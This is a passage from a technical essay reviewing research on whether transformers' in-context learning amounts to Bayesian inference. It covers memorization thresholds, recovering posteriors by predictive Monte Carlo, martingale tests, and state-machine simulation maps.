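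Training smaller networks four times as long did not move their threshold, which was between 2^11 and 2^12. This is evidence against undertraining as the explanation. More weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, and more layers or wider embeddings raised it in the small networks. These results point to a preference for simpler solutions. At M = 2^15, the memorizing predictor needs 32,768 vectors of eight numbers each, whereas ridge regression needs none. Raventós and colleagues go no further than suggesting some implicit form of regularization.

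Other kinds of diversity matter besides the number of tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) also studied linear functions but used a different notion of diversity, and again found a transition from specialized to general solutions.

### Generalizing first, memorizing later

The choice of predictor can also change during training. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, tracked two-layer transformers as they trained on the same kind of regression tasks. With 16 to 128 training tasks, the error on new tasks first fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose again as the network specialized to its training tasks. Networks trained on only a few tasks memorized them without first approaching ridge regression, while those trained on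 362 or more came to predict like ridge regression and continued to do so.

That puts the threshold in the low hundreds, far below the 2^14 or more that Raventós and colleagues reported. The two studies used different networks, noise levels and training schedules. So an experimenter who knows the training tasks, and even the distribution they were drawn from, still can't tell from these alone which prior a network's predictions will reflect.

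Carroll and colleagues explain the reversal as a tradeoff between loss and complexity. They borrow it from singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian inference over a network's weights. After n data points, that theory scores a solution approximately as

n × loss + λ × log n,

where a lower score is better and λ, the local learning coefficient, works like a count of the parameters that the solution really uses. Since n grows faster than log n, complexity matters most early on and loss matters most later. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that memorizing has a loss lower by 0.01 but a λ higher by 20. The general solution then has the better score until n reaches about 20,000.

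The measurements partly support this. The estimated λ of the memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks and passed that of the ridge-like networks at about the task diversity where the reversals began. Above 32 tasks, however, the estimate unexpectedly leveled off. The theory also implies that networks should always move away from ridge regression eventually, but those above the threshold never did. Carroll and colleagues leave this discrepancy open, and they claim only that gradient descent resembles Bayesian inference over weights.

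They also point out that the two predictors differ most early in a sequence, when there are fewer examples than unknown weights. Averaging over long sequences can therefore hide much of the difference.

### A weighted average of the two

Wurgaft and colleagues turned the tradeoff into a formula for the network's actual predictions. They trained transformers on three kinds of task: regression, a classification task, and urns, which are like the coins but with several types of ball. In each case they modeled the network's output as

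prediction = q × memorizing + (1 − q) × generalizing.

The weight q is the posterior probability of the memorizing predictor, given the training data. Its log odds are

log(q/(1−q)) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK^β,

where N is the amount of training and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is. ΔK^β stands for the difference between the two predictors' complexities, each raised to the power β. To estimate complexity, they compressed the code and data that each predictor needs and took the smallest file size. Only α, β and γ are free, and for each setting they fitted these three numbers to the predictions of networks from 11 training runs.

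The formula explained 97% of the variance in the regression networks' predictions, averaged over many variants of the setup, and it did similarly well on the other two tasks. It also held for combinations of training time and number of tasks that were left out of the fit. It correctly predicted that the time before a network turns to memorizing grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

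This bears on a disagreement with Raventós and colleagues. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even with many tasks, their urn networks drifted slowly toward the memorizing predictor. If the switching time grows that fast, a network that seems to have settled on the general solution may not have been trained long enough to switch. Part of the disagreement may also come from how the two groups measured their networks. Raventós and colleagues measured distance to ridge regression, while Wurgaft and colleagues measured which of the two predictors was closer. A network can get closer to both predictors at once, so the two measures can give different pictures of the same training run.

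The weighted average gives a Bayesian account of why training produces one predictor or the other, but q describes the training process and stays fixed throughout an episode. In the two-coin example with q = 1/4, the formula gives 1/4 × 0.76 + 3/4 × 0.55 = 0.60 after 11 heads and 9 tails. A statistician might start with a probability of 1/4 that the coin is one of the two training coins and 3/4 that its bias could be anything. The same flips are about 12 times as probable under the second hypothesis, so the statistician lowers the 1/4 to 0.03 and predicts 0.55. The network described by the formula does not update q in this way. At intermediate values of q, it therefore blends the predictions of two Bayesian predictors, and the result generally differs from what a Bayesian with both hypotheses would predict.

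Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only sequences from training tasks, so their results don't show what the networks do on a coin like the fair one, where the difference would be large. They conclude that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. That is reasonable, and their formula is testable, since it has only three free parameters and the data could easily have contradicted it. But their account treats the training process, rather than the trained network, as Bayesian inference over hypotheses. The prior is a preference for simplicity, and the network is the result of that process so far.

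All these studies classify networks by their predictions. Aswadi and colleagues have since found the same threshold and reversal in posteriors they recovered by sampling.

### Rearranged and withheld evidence

Besides testing on new tasks, researchers can separate candidates by breaking up clues that always go together in training. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a transformer on several interleaved number series. Each series follows its own fixed rule, and a label marks where a series starts or resumes. When an earlier series resumes, the label identifies it, and so does the first new value, because only one earlier series could have continued that way. The transformer could therefore use either clue to predict the second value correctly.

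Daniels and colleagues separated them with two tests. First, they swapped the label for that of another series. The network's prediction for the first value went wrong, as it should if it depended on the label, but its later predictions hardly changed. Then they arranged for all the series to continue with the same value, so that only the label distinguished them. With two series, the error on the second value rose from about 0.01 to nearly 1, even though the label still contained everything needed to predict that value and the network had just used it to predict the first. A Bayes-optimal predictor would use whichever clue was informative. The network had instead learned separate mechanisms for the two positions, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs gave little sign of the difference.

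In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) withheld one inference from training to see whether networks would make it anyway. Their data come in groups of three symbols. One symbol shows the value of a hidden cause, the *parent*, which is plus or minus with equal probability. The other two show its effects, the *children*, each of which copies the parent's value with probability p. The three symbols appear in random order. Each of the three contexts has its own six symbols and its own value of p (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9).

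If both children come first, the network has to infer the cause from its effects. With p = 0.8, one plus child makes the odds of a plus parent 4 to 1, and a second makes them 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If the two children disagree, the probability is 1/2. Each child raises or lowers the log odds by the same amount, log(p/(1−p)).

For each network, Mohammadpour and Franke chose one context and, in that context, removed the parent from the training signal whenever it followed both children. The network could still learn what one child implies in that context and how to combine two children in the other contexts, but it never had to combine two in the chosen one. They trained 45 small networks of 4,051 parameters each, 15 per context.

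In the withheld cases, the networks' divergence from the exact Bayesian answer was about ten times their average over all positions, but far below that of a random baseline. The log odds were right after one child, but after two agreeing children they were less than double that value. So the networks extended the inference to the new case but gave the combined evidence too little weight. However, for each network, Mohammadpour and Franke kept the checkpoint closest to the exact Bayesian probabilities on a validation set. If that set included the withheld cases, this favored checkpoints that happened to generalize.

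Mohammadpour and Franke also examined the networks' internal states. The vectors for the symbols were arranged by role (parent or child) and value in much the same way in every context. After the attention step, one direction in the internal state indicated which value the evidence favored, or neither if the children disagreed. A final rescaling step strengthened this signal when two children agreed, but less so in the withheld context, which accounts for the shortfall. When they pushed the internal state along that direction, the predictions for the parent and for a child that had not yet appeared changed together, in nearly the proportion that Bayes' rule prescribes.

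They call the mechanism "an implementation of genuine Bayesian inference for the task". "Approximate" would suit the withheld cases better than "genuine", but a table with a separate entry for each pair of symbols would have given no useful answer in those cases. The results are therefore good evidence that the networks learned a common rule for combining evidence in different contexts.

### The Bayesian transfer test

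Vision researchers faced the same problem earlier. People often combine visual cues almost as well as an ideal Bayesian observer, and some researchers concluded that the brain does Bayesian calculations. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, replied that near-ideal performance is necessary for that claim but only weak evidence for it. They described a process that combines cues nearly optimally but bears little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory. They proposed a stronger test called *transfer*, which checks whether an observer can handle a novel task in a familiar setting, or a familiar task in a novel setting, without further learning.

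A Bayesian decision combines a prior, a likelihood (how probable each observation is under each hypothesis) and payoffs. A system that keeps these separate can replace one and still use the others. A system that has only learned which response goes with which input can't do this, because it has no separate parts.

For example, a ball is red or blue. Half the balls in box A are red, and 80% of those in box B. A good sensor reports the right color 90% of the time, and a poor one 60%. If the sensor reports blue, the probability that the ball is red is:

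| | Good sensor | Poor sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Box A | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Box B | 0.31 | 0.73 |

Suppose an agent trains on every combination except box B with the poor sensor. In all three familiar cases, a report of blue means the ball is probably blue. An agent that copies the nearest familiar case, or averages them, will therefore say blue in the new case. An agent that combines what it has learned about box B with what it has learned about the poor sensor will say red. If a wrong answer of "red" is then penalized three times as heavily as a wrong answer of "blue", the agent should say red only if its probability for red is above 3/4. That probability is still 0.73, so the agent should switch to blue.

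By this standard, the new-task experiments of Raventós and colleagues are not transfer tests. The input contains no information that the prior has changed, so an ideal agent with the memorizing prior would keep making errors on the new tasks. Good performance on these tasks shows that the network's predictions reflect a wider prior, but not that the network could switch from one prior to another.

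The wind-tunnel study's hidden Markov task comes closer to testing this, because a header gives new probabilities for each sequence and the best transformers use them almost perfectly. But the transformers were trained on such headers, so using them is not a new task. The experiment by Daniels and colleagues resembles a transfer test that the network failed. It had learned to use the labels for one prediction but could not use them for the next one when they became the only clue. Kuo and colleagues ran transfer tests on agents with predictive modules.

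Of the experiments here, Mohammadpour and Franke's comes closest. Their networks had to combine the strength of the evidence from one context in a way they had been trained to use only in others. But the parent's prior was always 1/2 and there were no payoffs, so the experiment tested only the handling of evidence. A fuller version would signal the prior, the reliability of the evidence and the payoffs separately in the input, and withhold some combinations of them from training.

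A network could pass even that test without representing a distribution over hypotheses. In the ball example, it could learn one number for each box and one for each sensor report, and add them. If those numbers are log odds, the sum is exactly what Bayes' rule gives.

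## Can a posterior be recovered from behavior alone?

Even if nothing inside a network represents a distribution over hypotheses, its outputs may imply one. In the coin game, an agent with the uniform prior Beta(1,1) and an agent with the prior Beta(10,10), which favors nearly fair coins, both give heads a probability of 1/2 on the first flip. After one head, the first agent's prediction rises to 2/3 and the second's only to 11/21, or about 0.52. An observer can infer the mean of each prior from the first prediction, but needs the size of the revision to infer how spread out the prior is.

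An agent's probability for two heads in a row is the average of θ² over its prior, so its prediction after one head is

E[θ²] / E[θ].

E[θ] is 1/2 for both agents, but E[θ²] is 1/3 under Beta(1,1) and 11/42 under Beta(10,10). Subtracting the square of the mean gives variances of 1/12 and 1/84. So an experimenter can calculate a prior's variance from two predictions, without looking inside the agent.

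### De Finetti's theorem

That calculation assumes that the agent has a prior over the coin's bias. A theorem by the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti shows when a predictor's outputs justify the assumption. A sequence is *exchangeable* if reordering its items never changes its probability, so that heads-heads-tails is exactly as probable as tails-heads-heads. If a predictor's probabilities have this property for sequences of every length, then there is exactly one distribution Π over θ such that

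P(a given sequence with h heads and t tails) = ∫ θ^h (1−θ)^t dΠ(θ).

The predictor then behaves exactly like a Bayesian with the prior Π, however it computes its answers.

If we draw an endless series of flips from the predictor's own probabilities, the share of heads settles at some value, and Π is the distribution of that value. If we start the series after the predictor has seen some real flips, the distribution of the long-run share of heads is the posterior. Anyone who knew the predictor's probabilities for every possible sequence of future flips would therefore know its posterior exactly.

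### What a finite episode leaves open

A real episode has a finite number of flips, T. Since h + t is at most T, multiplying out θ^h (1−θ)^t gives no power of θ higher than θ^T. Every prediction in the episode therefore depends only on the prior's first T *moments*, the averages E[θ], E[θ²] and so on up to E[θ^T]. These moments are also the probabilities of one head, two heads in a row and so on up to T heads, so behavior over T flips determines them and nothing else about the prior.

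Agents with very different priors can behave identically. Suppose episodes last three flips, and an agent's prior allows only two coins, with biases of 0.211 and 0.789 (1/2 ± 1/√12), each with probability 1/2. The first three moments of this prior are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the same as those of the uniform prior. So an agent that considers only these two coins possible makes the same three predictions as an agent that considers every coin possible, whatever the flips. Their predictions would first differ on a fourth flip. After three heads, the probability of another head is 0.80 under the uniform prior and 0.78 under the two-coin prior.

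For 20 flips, a prior with 11 suitably chosen and weighted biases gives the same predictions as the uniform prior throughout, which follows from Gaussian quadrature, a standard method of numerical integration. Memorizing and generalizing predictors can therefore behave identically within an episode for some sets of training tasks. Behavior constrains the posterior even less as the episode goes on. After n of the T flips, the remaining predictions determine only the first T − n moments of the posterior, and before the last flip they determine only its mean. An experimenter who already knows that the prior is some Beta distribution needs just two moments to identify it, but the agent's behavior alone can't establish that the prior is a Beta distribution.

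Human subjects are also harder to study because each person experiences only one history. In *Inferring an Observer's Prediction Strategy in Sequence Learning Experiments*, Uppal, Ferdinand and Marzen (2020) studied Bayesian observers who sometimes ignore data. They found that an experimenter can infer the form of such an observer's model from its predictions of simple binary sequences, but may need several "clones" of the observer to find the parameter values. With a frozen-weight network, the experimenter can get as many clones as needed by resetting the network and trying another history.

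### Predictive Monte Carlo

Aswadi and colleagues use this freedom to sample a network's posterior. In their example of how comparing predictions can mislead, a regression has two unknown weights. The only observation has inputs 1 and 1 and output 1, so the weights should add up to about 1. Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior is a single cloud centered on (0.5, 0.5). Under a *spike-and-slab* prior, which puts extra probability on weights of zero, the posterior has the same center but a very different shape. For new inputs of 1 and −1, the mean prediction is the same under both posteriors, but the full predicted distribution has one peak in the Gaussian case and two in the spike-and-slab case. Many regression studies train networks to output only the mean, and these posteriors can't be distinguished by comparing means.

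Their alternative, *predictive Monte Carlo*, comes from Bayesian statistics and needs only a network that outputs a distribution for the next item:

1. Give the network a prompt, such as 32 flips of a coin.
2. Draw the next flip from the network's own predicted distribution and add it to the sequence.
3. Repeat step 2 until the sequence is long.
4. Calculate the parameter from the completed sequence. For a coin, this is the share of heads.
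5. Return to the original prompt and repeat the whole procedure many times.

The values from step 4 are approximate samples from the posterior. An empty prompt gives samples from the prior.

Aswadi and colleagues first illustrated the method on a small transformer trained on coin flips, with a uniform prior over each coin's bias. For a prompt with 5 heads and 27 tails, they ran 1,000 continuations of 450 flips each. The shares of heads closely followed the exact posterior, Beta(6,28). With an empty prompt, they closely followed the uniform prior. Stopping at 450 flips introduces a small error even for a perfect predictor, whose samples would have a standard deviation of 0.062 instead of the correct 0.064.

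They then trained networks on three families of tasks:

| | Hidden parameter | Estimate from a completed sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Urns | proportions of 12 kinds of ball | share of each kind |
| Linear regression | eight weights | least-squares fit |
| Markov chains | chances of moving between 10 states | frequency of each transition |

Markov chains are not exchangeable, since each state depends on the one before. They have a weaker symmetry, in which the probability of a sequence depends only on its first state and on how often each transition occurs. Diaconis and Freedman proved a counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for Markov chains.

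When the networks had only a few training tasks (eight for urns and regression, four for Markov chains), the recovered prior matched the set of training tasks. On prompts from those tasks, the recovered posterior matched the memorizing predictor's posterior, though less clearly for Markov chains. The recovered posteriors also showed the familiar shift toward generalizing as the number of tasks grew. With 32 tasks for urns and regression and eight for Markov chains, they showed the return to memorizing late in training.

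The urn results best show what the method adds. On prompts of 16 balls, the shift from memorizing to generalizing was visible in a comparison of the recovered posteriors but not in a comparison of next-ball predictions. The posteriors also reflect how a network would respond to the next 239 balls, so they can reveal differences that do not appear in the first 16 predictions.

In regression, when the network trained on eight tasks was prompted with new tasks, the method recovered a posterior that matched neither the memorizing nor the generalizing one. Aswadi and colleagues give two possible explanations and cannot say which is right. The network may behave as if it had some third posterior on such prompts. Or its simulated sequences may not be even approximately exchangeable, in which case the least-squares fits are not samples from any posterior. Training does little to make the network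 continue such prompts coherently, so the second explanation is a serious possibility.

### The martingale condition

Predictive Monte Carlo feeds a network its own simulated flips as if they were data. On average, these flips don't change the predictions of a Bayesian who treats the order of flips as irrelevant. After heads, tails, heads, the agent with a uniform prior predicts heads with probability 3/5. A simulated flip comes up heads with probability 3/5, which moves the prediction to 2/3, and tails with probability 2/5, which moves it to 1/2. The average of the new predictions is 3/5 × 2/3 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 3/5, the same as the original prediction. A quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals its current value is called a *martingale*.

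The condition is necessary for exchangeable predictions but not sufficient. Suppose a program starts with a 1/2 probability of heads and after every flip moves its prediction a quarter of the way toward the outcome. Its prediction has no average drift, but the probability it gives heads is 0.47 after heads then tails and 0.53 after tails then heads, so no prior over a fixed bias can produce its behavior. If it runs on its own simulated flips, it ends up nearly certain of either heads or tails.

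A failure also doesn't rule out every kind of Bayesian, because the test applies only to those who assume exchangeable data. A Bayesian who suspects that the coin is gradually wearing down may expect later flips to differ from the next one, so their next-flip predictions can drift.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applied the test to the language models of its time. The models read a list of 50 coin flips and continued it, and the experimenters compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian with a uniform prior. Continuations of 25 flips mostly stayed within the expected range, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but continuations of 100 flips fell outside it more often. When the data were numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. When the data were invented patient records written in words,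 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed. The spread of the recovered posterior should also shrink at a known rate as the list of flips gets longer, but it shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning in these models is Bayesian. This is right for exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data, but they also point out that small lapses accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of a lapse on each flip, the chance of at least one lapse is 22% over 25 flips and 63% over 100. A model could therefore be close to Bayesian on nearly every flip and still fail the longer test. However, the accumulated lapses are a problem for anyone who wants to recover a posterior from long continuations.

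### Later tests

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the test to multiple-choice questions. They had a language model answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its own answers add no new evidence, so its probabilities should not drift. Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers into the prompt greatly reduced the early drift, as did additional training for consistency.

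Kim and colleagues' accuracy figures cast doubt on their suggestion that the model has a coherent "true" belief state which it cannot access at first. On a benchmark of commonsense questions, the probabilities estimated from repeated answers picked the correct option 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model answered directly. Including five sampled answers in the prompt brought accuracy back to 78%. The instruction to keep answering seems to have changed the model's behavior, so the probabilities that its repeated answers settle on need not match those expressed in its first answer. Kim and colleagues also stress that stable averages do not prove the martingale property, and that the property does not guarantee good calibration.

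Researchers have also tested TabPFN, the transformer for small tables. According to a review by Aswadi and colleagues, one group found that it violates the martingale condition, and another found that it also violates a looser version, even though the posteriors recovered from it were stable and covered the truth about as often as they should. Fortini, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, loosened the condition further. Their checks gave positive results for a small transformer trained on coin flips but were inconclusive for TabPFN. The checks still need too many simulated continuations to be practical for a large network, which is why Aswadi and colleagues could not explain their mismatch.

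A related test uses real evidence instead of simulated data. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's prior belief predicts the direction of its next revision. For a Bayesian, the two should be uncorrelated, whereas a model that tends to become more confident in whatever it already favors will show a positive correlation. Random noise in the reported beliefs can distort the measurement, since an unusually high report tends to be followed by a lower one. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) corrects for this by using the belief from one step earlier.

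A Bayesian cannot predict its own revisions, but an outsider who knows more about the source of the evidence may be able to. For example, an agent with a uniform prior over a coin's bias that only ever receives nearly fair coins will make early predictions that are too extreme, then predictably move back toward 1/2. An agent may therefore fail this kind of test because its prior is wrong, even if it updates that prior correctly.

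### Nearly optimal predictions with the wrong posterior

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept the earlier failures but dispute the conclusion drawn from them. A transformer's predictions change with the order of its examples. This rules out an exact Bayesian posterior over a fixed coin, but it may add very little to the log loss. Suppose the Bayesian answer is 0.60, and a model gives 0.55 for one order of the flips and 0.65 for another. The average of its predictions matches the Bayesian answer, and using a single order adds about 0.008 bits of expected log loss per prediction. Chlon and colleagues prove that the expected loss always equals the loss of the order-averaged prediction plus an extra loss from relying on one order.

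After 256 coin flips, the language models Qwen2.5 7B and 14B did only slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor, by 0.020 and 0.011 bits per flip, once the experimenters had mixed 1% of a uniform guess into the models' predictions. In small transformers trained from scratch, the order effect vanished when the experimenters removed the information about position, so it comes from how the network encodes order.

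But after so many flips, almost any sensible method gives the same answer, so Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a rule that predicts the observed frequency. With only four examples of a four-symbol sequence, the 7B model's order-averaged predictions were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian answer than to the frequency rule. The frequency rule is easy to beat because it gives zero probability to symbols that have not yet appeared. A comparison with Laplace's rule, which adds one to each count, showed no consistent difference, but Laplace's rule is itself Bayesian.

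An agent can predict almost optimally without having a correct posterior. Suppose an agent with a uniform prior stops updating after 256 flips and repeats its last prediction forever. Unless the coin is extremely biased, this adds only about 0.2 bits to its total loss over the next 256 flips, or less than 0.001 bits per flip. But the share of heads in its simulated continuations now always settles at the same value, so its recovered posterior is a single point, which implies complete certainty about the coin's bias. The agent would also pass the drift test, because its prediction never changes. Chlon and colleagues do not claim that language models have literal posteriors, and their results would not support that claim.

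### Do Bayesian models offer more than predictions?

Psychologists have argued over a similar point. Binz and colleagues proposed meta-learned networks as models of human learning, partly because such networks can learn the same posterior predictive as a Bayesian model. Székely and Orbán (2024), in *Bayes beyond the predictive distribution*, raised two objections. First, the posterior predictive depends on the prior, most of all when data are scarce, and it is unclear which prior a meta-learned network implicitly uses. The equivalence is easier to establish with plenty of data, but then the prior hardly matters. Second, a Bayesian model provides more than predictions, because its builder has to state a prior and a likelihood. These are hypotheses about how people understand a task, and experiments can test them against alternatives.

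Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) call this a "wrong dichotomy" in their reply, *Meta-learning*. A researcher can state the same hypotheses as a distribution of tasks, train a network on samples from it, and compare that network with networks trained on other distributions. Training needs only samples from the prior, not a formula for it. Researchers can even collect the samples from people or the real world, so they can use the method where nobody could write down a Bayesian model.

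This answers the second objection well, since the training distribution can carry the same assumptions as an explicit prior. It is less convincing on the first. The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found shows that choosing the training distribution is not enough to know a network's implicit prior. Predictive Monte Carlo can be used to check that prior, though finite episodes and approximate exchangeability limit the check.

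### A posterior that nothing stores

Aswadi and colleagues take agreement between the recovered and exact distributions as evidence that a network encodes the prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. But their method uses only predictions, so it cannot distinguish between systems that always make the same predictions. The coin program that keeps a list of flips and looks up its answers in a table would pass their test perfectly. No entry in the table is a distribution over biases, but after heads, tails, heads, predictive Monte Carlo would still return Beta(3,2), which the experimenter assembles from hundreds of later lookups.

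The recovered posterior can change while the agent's current state stays the same. Suppose someone edits the counting program so that, from the 300th flip on, it instead moves its prediction a quarter of the way toward each outcome. After heads, tails, heads, it still stores two heads and one tail and predicts 3/5, and it would still pass the drift test. But its long simulated sequences now end in almost all heads or almost all tails. The posterior recovered after three flips therefore changes from Beta(3,2) to one that gives a probability of 3/5 to a coin that always lands heads and 2/5 to one that always lands tails.

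A posterior recovered from behavior is a property of the predictor's whole input-output function, including its responses to sequences it may never receive. The predictor's internal state after three coin flips might also encode that posterior, but we could only establish this by examining the internal states.

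## What does it mean for one agent to simulate another, and what does that add?

To compare the internal states of two machines, an experimenter first has to decide which states correspond. A network's 64 numbers can't equal a pair of counts, so Mikulik and colleagues look for a map from one machine's states to the other's that stays correct while both read the same inputs.

### A map that holds at every step

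Take two deterministic state machines, N and M, each with a fixed start state. Let φ be a function that assigns one state of M to every state of N. It is a simulation if it meets a condition on transitions and a condition on outputs. If some inputs take N through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the same inputs must take M from its own start through φ(s₀), φ(s₁), …, φ(s_T). And N in state s must give the same output as M in state φ(s), whatever the next input. With g for the update rules and f for the output rules, this means

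φ(g_N(x, s)) = g_M(x, φ(s)) and f_N(x, s) = f_M(x, φ(s)).

According to the first equation, updating and then translating leads to the same state as translating and then updating.

Two of the coin programs from earlier show how this works. The counting program stores heads h and tails t, and the correcting program stores its prediction p and the number of flips n. The map sends the counts (h, t) to p = (h+1)/(n+2), with n = h + t. If the next flip is heads, the counting program moves to (h+1, t), which translates to a prediction of (h+2)/(n+3). The correcting program gets p + (1 − p)/(n+3), which simplifies to the same fraction. Tails works the same way. This algebra proves, without testing any sequences, that the two programs agree on flip sequences of every length.

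The map must also send one agent's start state to the other's. Suppose a second counting agent has the prior Beta(2,1) instead of the uniform one. It always predicts what the uniform agent would predict after one extra head, so the map from (h, t) to (h+1, t) preserves every update and every output. But this map sends the second agent's start state to the uniform agent's state after one head, so the condition on start states rules it out. The two agents share an update rule but have different priors. Before the first flip, the second agent gives heads a probability of 2/3, while the uniform agent gives it 1/2.

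### Milner's ideal program

The definition comes from the theory of transition systems, where computer scientists use it to prove programs correct. *where simulation came from* (2025) traces the term to a handwritten 1970 memo by the British computer scientist Robin Milner. Milner noticed that programmers often store data in an awkward form to save time or memory but still think about it in a more natural form. In one of his examples, a program replaces every occurrence of one character in a text with another text, so that "foo" becomes "fbarbar" when "bar" replaces each "o". The real program manipulates arrays of characters, while the programmer has in mind an ideal, unwritten program that works on whole strings.

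Milner wanted to find a map from the states of the real program to those of the ideal one. If such a map exists and the ideal program is correct, then the real program is correct too. The method is attractive because each check is local, involving only one step from one pair of corresponding states. Automata theorists already knew the underlying idea as a weak homomorphism, and Milner called it "simulation".

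Milner's larger aim was to say when two programs express the same algorithm. In *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (1971), he groups programs that simulate each other into classes and calls the classes "approximations to the algorithms" that their members express. Mikulik and colleagues have a similar aim in calling two machines computationally equivalent if maps exist between them in both directions.

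Sources use "simulates" in opposite directions, though. In Milner's memo, the real program simulates the ideal one, and the map runs from real states to ideal states. Mikulik and colleagues say that M simulates N when the map runs from N's states to M's. A map from a network's states to the Bayesian agent's counts would therefore show that the network simulates the Bayesian agent in Milner's usage, but that the Bayesian agent simulates the network in theirs. It is safer to state which agent's states map to the other's.

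### Lists of flips and counts of flips

Over 20 flips, the program that keeps the whole list and looks up its predictions has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰ = 2,097,151 possible states, including the empty list, while the counting program has 1 + 2 + 3 + … + 21 = 231.

We can map each list to counts by counting its heads and tails. Adding a flip to the list and then counting gives the same result as counting first and then adding one to the matching count, and the table contains the right predictions, so both conditions hold. No map from counts to lists meets both conditions, because a function can send the counts (1,1) to only one of the lists heads-tails and tails-heads. If it sends them to heads-tails, the transition condition fails whenever the flips were tails and then heads.

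The counting program cannot merge any two pairs of counts into one state without eventually making a wrong prediction. For example, (1,1) and (2,2) both give a prediction of 1/2, but one more head moves it to 3/5 in the first case and 4/7 in the second. In general, a head raises a prediction p made after n flips by (1 − p)/(n + 3). Two different pairs that give the same prediction must have different n, so their predictions will differ after one more head.

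*Minimality Notions via Factorization Systems and Examples* (2022) describes minimization as merging states that behave alike and dropping states that no input sequence can reach. In the counting program, no two states behave alike and every state can be reached, so it is minimal.

A program that stores both counts is minimal for the uniform prior, but it stores more than it needs to if the only possible coins have biases of 0.2 and 0.8. An agent with that prior computes odds that depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, so 41 states are enough for 20 flips. After a head and then a tail, this agent is back in its starting state.

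### The map to the minimal machine comes free

The list program has a map to the counts although it does no counting at all. That isn't peculiar to this example. Suppose a machine M agrees with a minimal machine N on every input sequence. Then a map from M's reachable states to N's states always exists, and an experimenter can construct it without knowing anything about how M works:

1. Take any state s of M that some input sequence reaches. Feed the same sequence to N, and let φ(s) be the state in which N ends up.
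2. Another sequence might also take M to s. From s onward, M gives the same outputs whichever of the two sequences came before. N agrees with M everywhere, so N's outputs after the two sequences must also be the same from then on.
3. N is minimal, so two states with the same outputs on all continuations are one state. Both sequences therefore lead N to the same place, and φ(s) has a single value.
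4. One more input x takes M from s to its next state and N from φ(s) to its next state. By the construction in step 1, those next states correspond. The outputs match because the machines agree on all sequences.

The map covers all of N's states, since some sequence reaches each of them. It is also the only possible map, because the conditions on start states and transitions determine where each reachable state goes. *Automata Learning* (2019) states the general theorem for machines that accept or reject their input. *Automata Minimization* (2017) states a closely related result, that the minimal automaton "divides" every other automaton for the same language, which roughly means that merging states in part of the larger automaton produces the minimal one. The four steps above work for machines with any outputs, not just accept and reject.

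Conversely, if a map from M to N exists, M and N start in corresponding states, stay in corresponding states and give the same outputs. So when agreement is exact, the network's states map onto the Bayesian agent's if and only if the network always predicts what the Bayesian agent predicts. Once we know that the predictions always match, showing that the states map tells us nothing more.

This holds because the definition doesn't restrict what φ can compute, so finding a map between internal states isn't necessarily a discovery about the inside of a machine. For the list program, all the counting happens in φ. In the coin game, φ needs only the output and the number of flips so far, because a prediction of 3/5 after three flips can only mean two heads and one tail.

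Requiring a simple map is of limited help. If the list program stores its flips as two rows of zeros and ones, one marking the heads and the other the tails, then adding up each row gives the counts. This is a linear map, one of the simplest kinds. If the program stores the same list as an arbitrary code number, the map to the counts is highly irregular. Neither version keeps a count, and the maps differ only because the two versions store the flips differently.

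### What the map back adds

Suppose there is also a map from N's states to M's. Then any two histories that lead N to the same state also lead M to the same state, so on its reachable states M is a copy of N with different labels. Agreement in behavior already guaranteed the map from M to the minimal machine N, so the reverse map adds only the fact that M is minimal too.

The stricter definition of Mikulik and colleagues can distinguish the list program from the counting program only because it requires φ to be a function, which gives each state a single value. Computer scientists now usually define a simulation as a relation, which may pair one state with several others. A relation can pair the counts (1,1) with both heads-tails and tails-heads, and then the list program and the counting program simulate each other. The same is true of any two deterministic machines that agree on all inputs,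 because a relation can pair two states whenever some input sequence leads to both, and each machine can then match every move of the other. Under the relational definition, two-way simulation of deterministic machines is therefore the same as behavioral equivalence.

Ortega and colleagues point out that when two arrows lead into one state, the machine uses the same computation for everything that follows either history, and that a minimal machine captures all the symmetries of its task in this way. Minimality also limits what a new readout could recover from a state. An experimenter could attach a new readout to the list program and get it to report the first flip. After one head and one tail, no readout of the counting program could do better than guess, because the program's state doesn't record which came first.

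But it is strange to require a Bayesian agent to be minimal. A statistician who updates a posterior perfectly and also records every flip in a notebook is still Bayesian, even though no map runs from the posterior to the notebook's contents. So if the map from the Bayesian agent's states to a network's fails, this may only mean that the network stores more than it needs. A transformer can hardly avoid doing so, because it stores keys and values for every flip.

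### Where the proof stops

The proof assumes that the machines agree exactly and that they do so on input sequences of every length. Trained networks don't fully meet either assumption. The proof also covers only states that some input sequence reaches, which matters once an experimenter interferes with a network.

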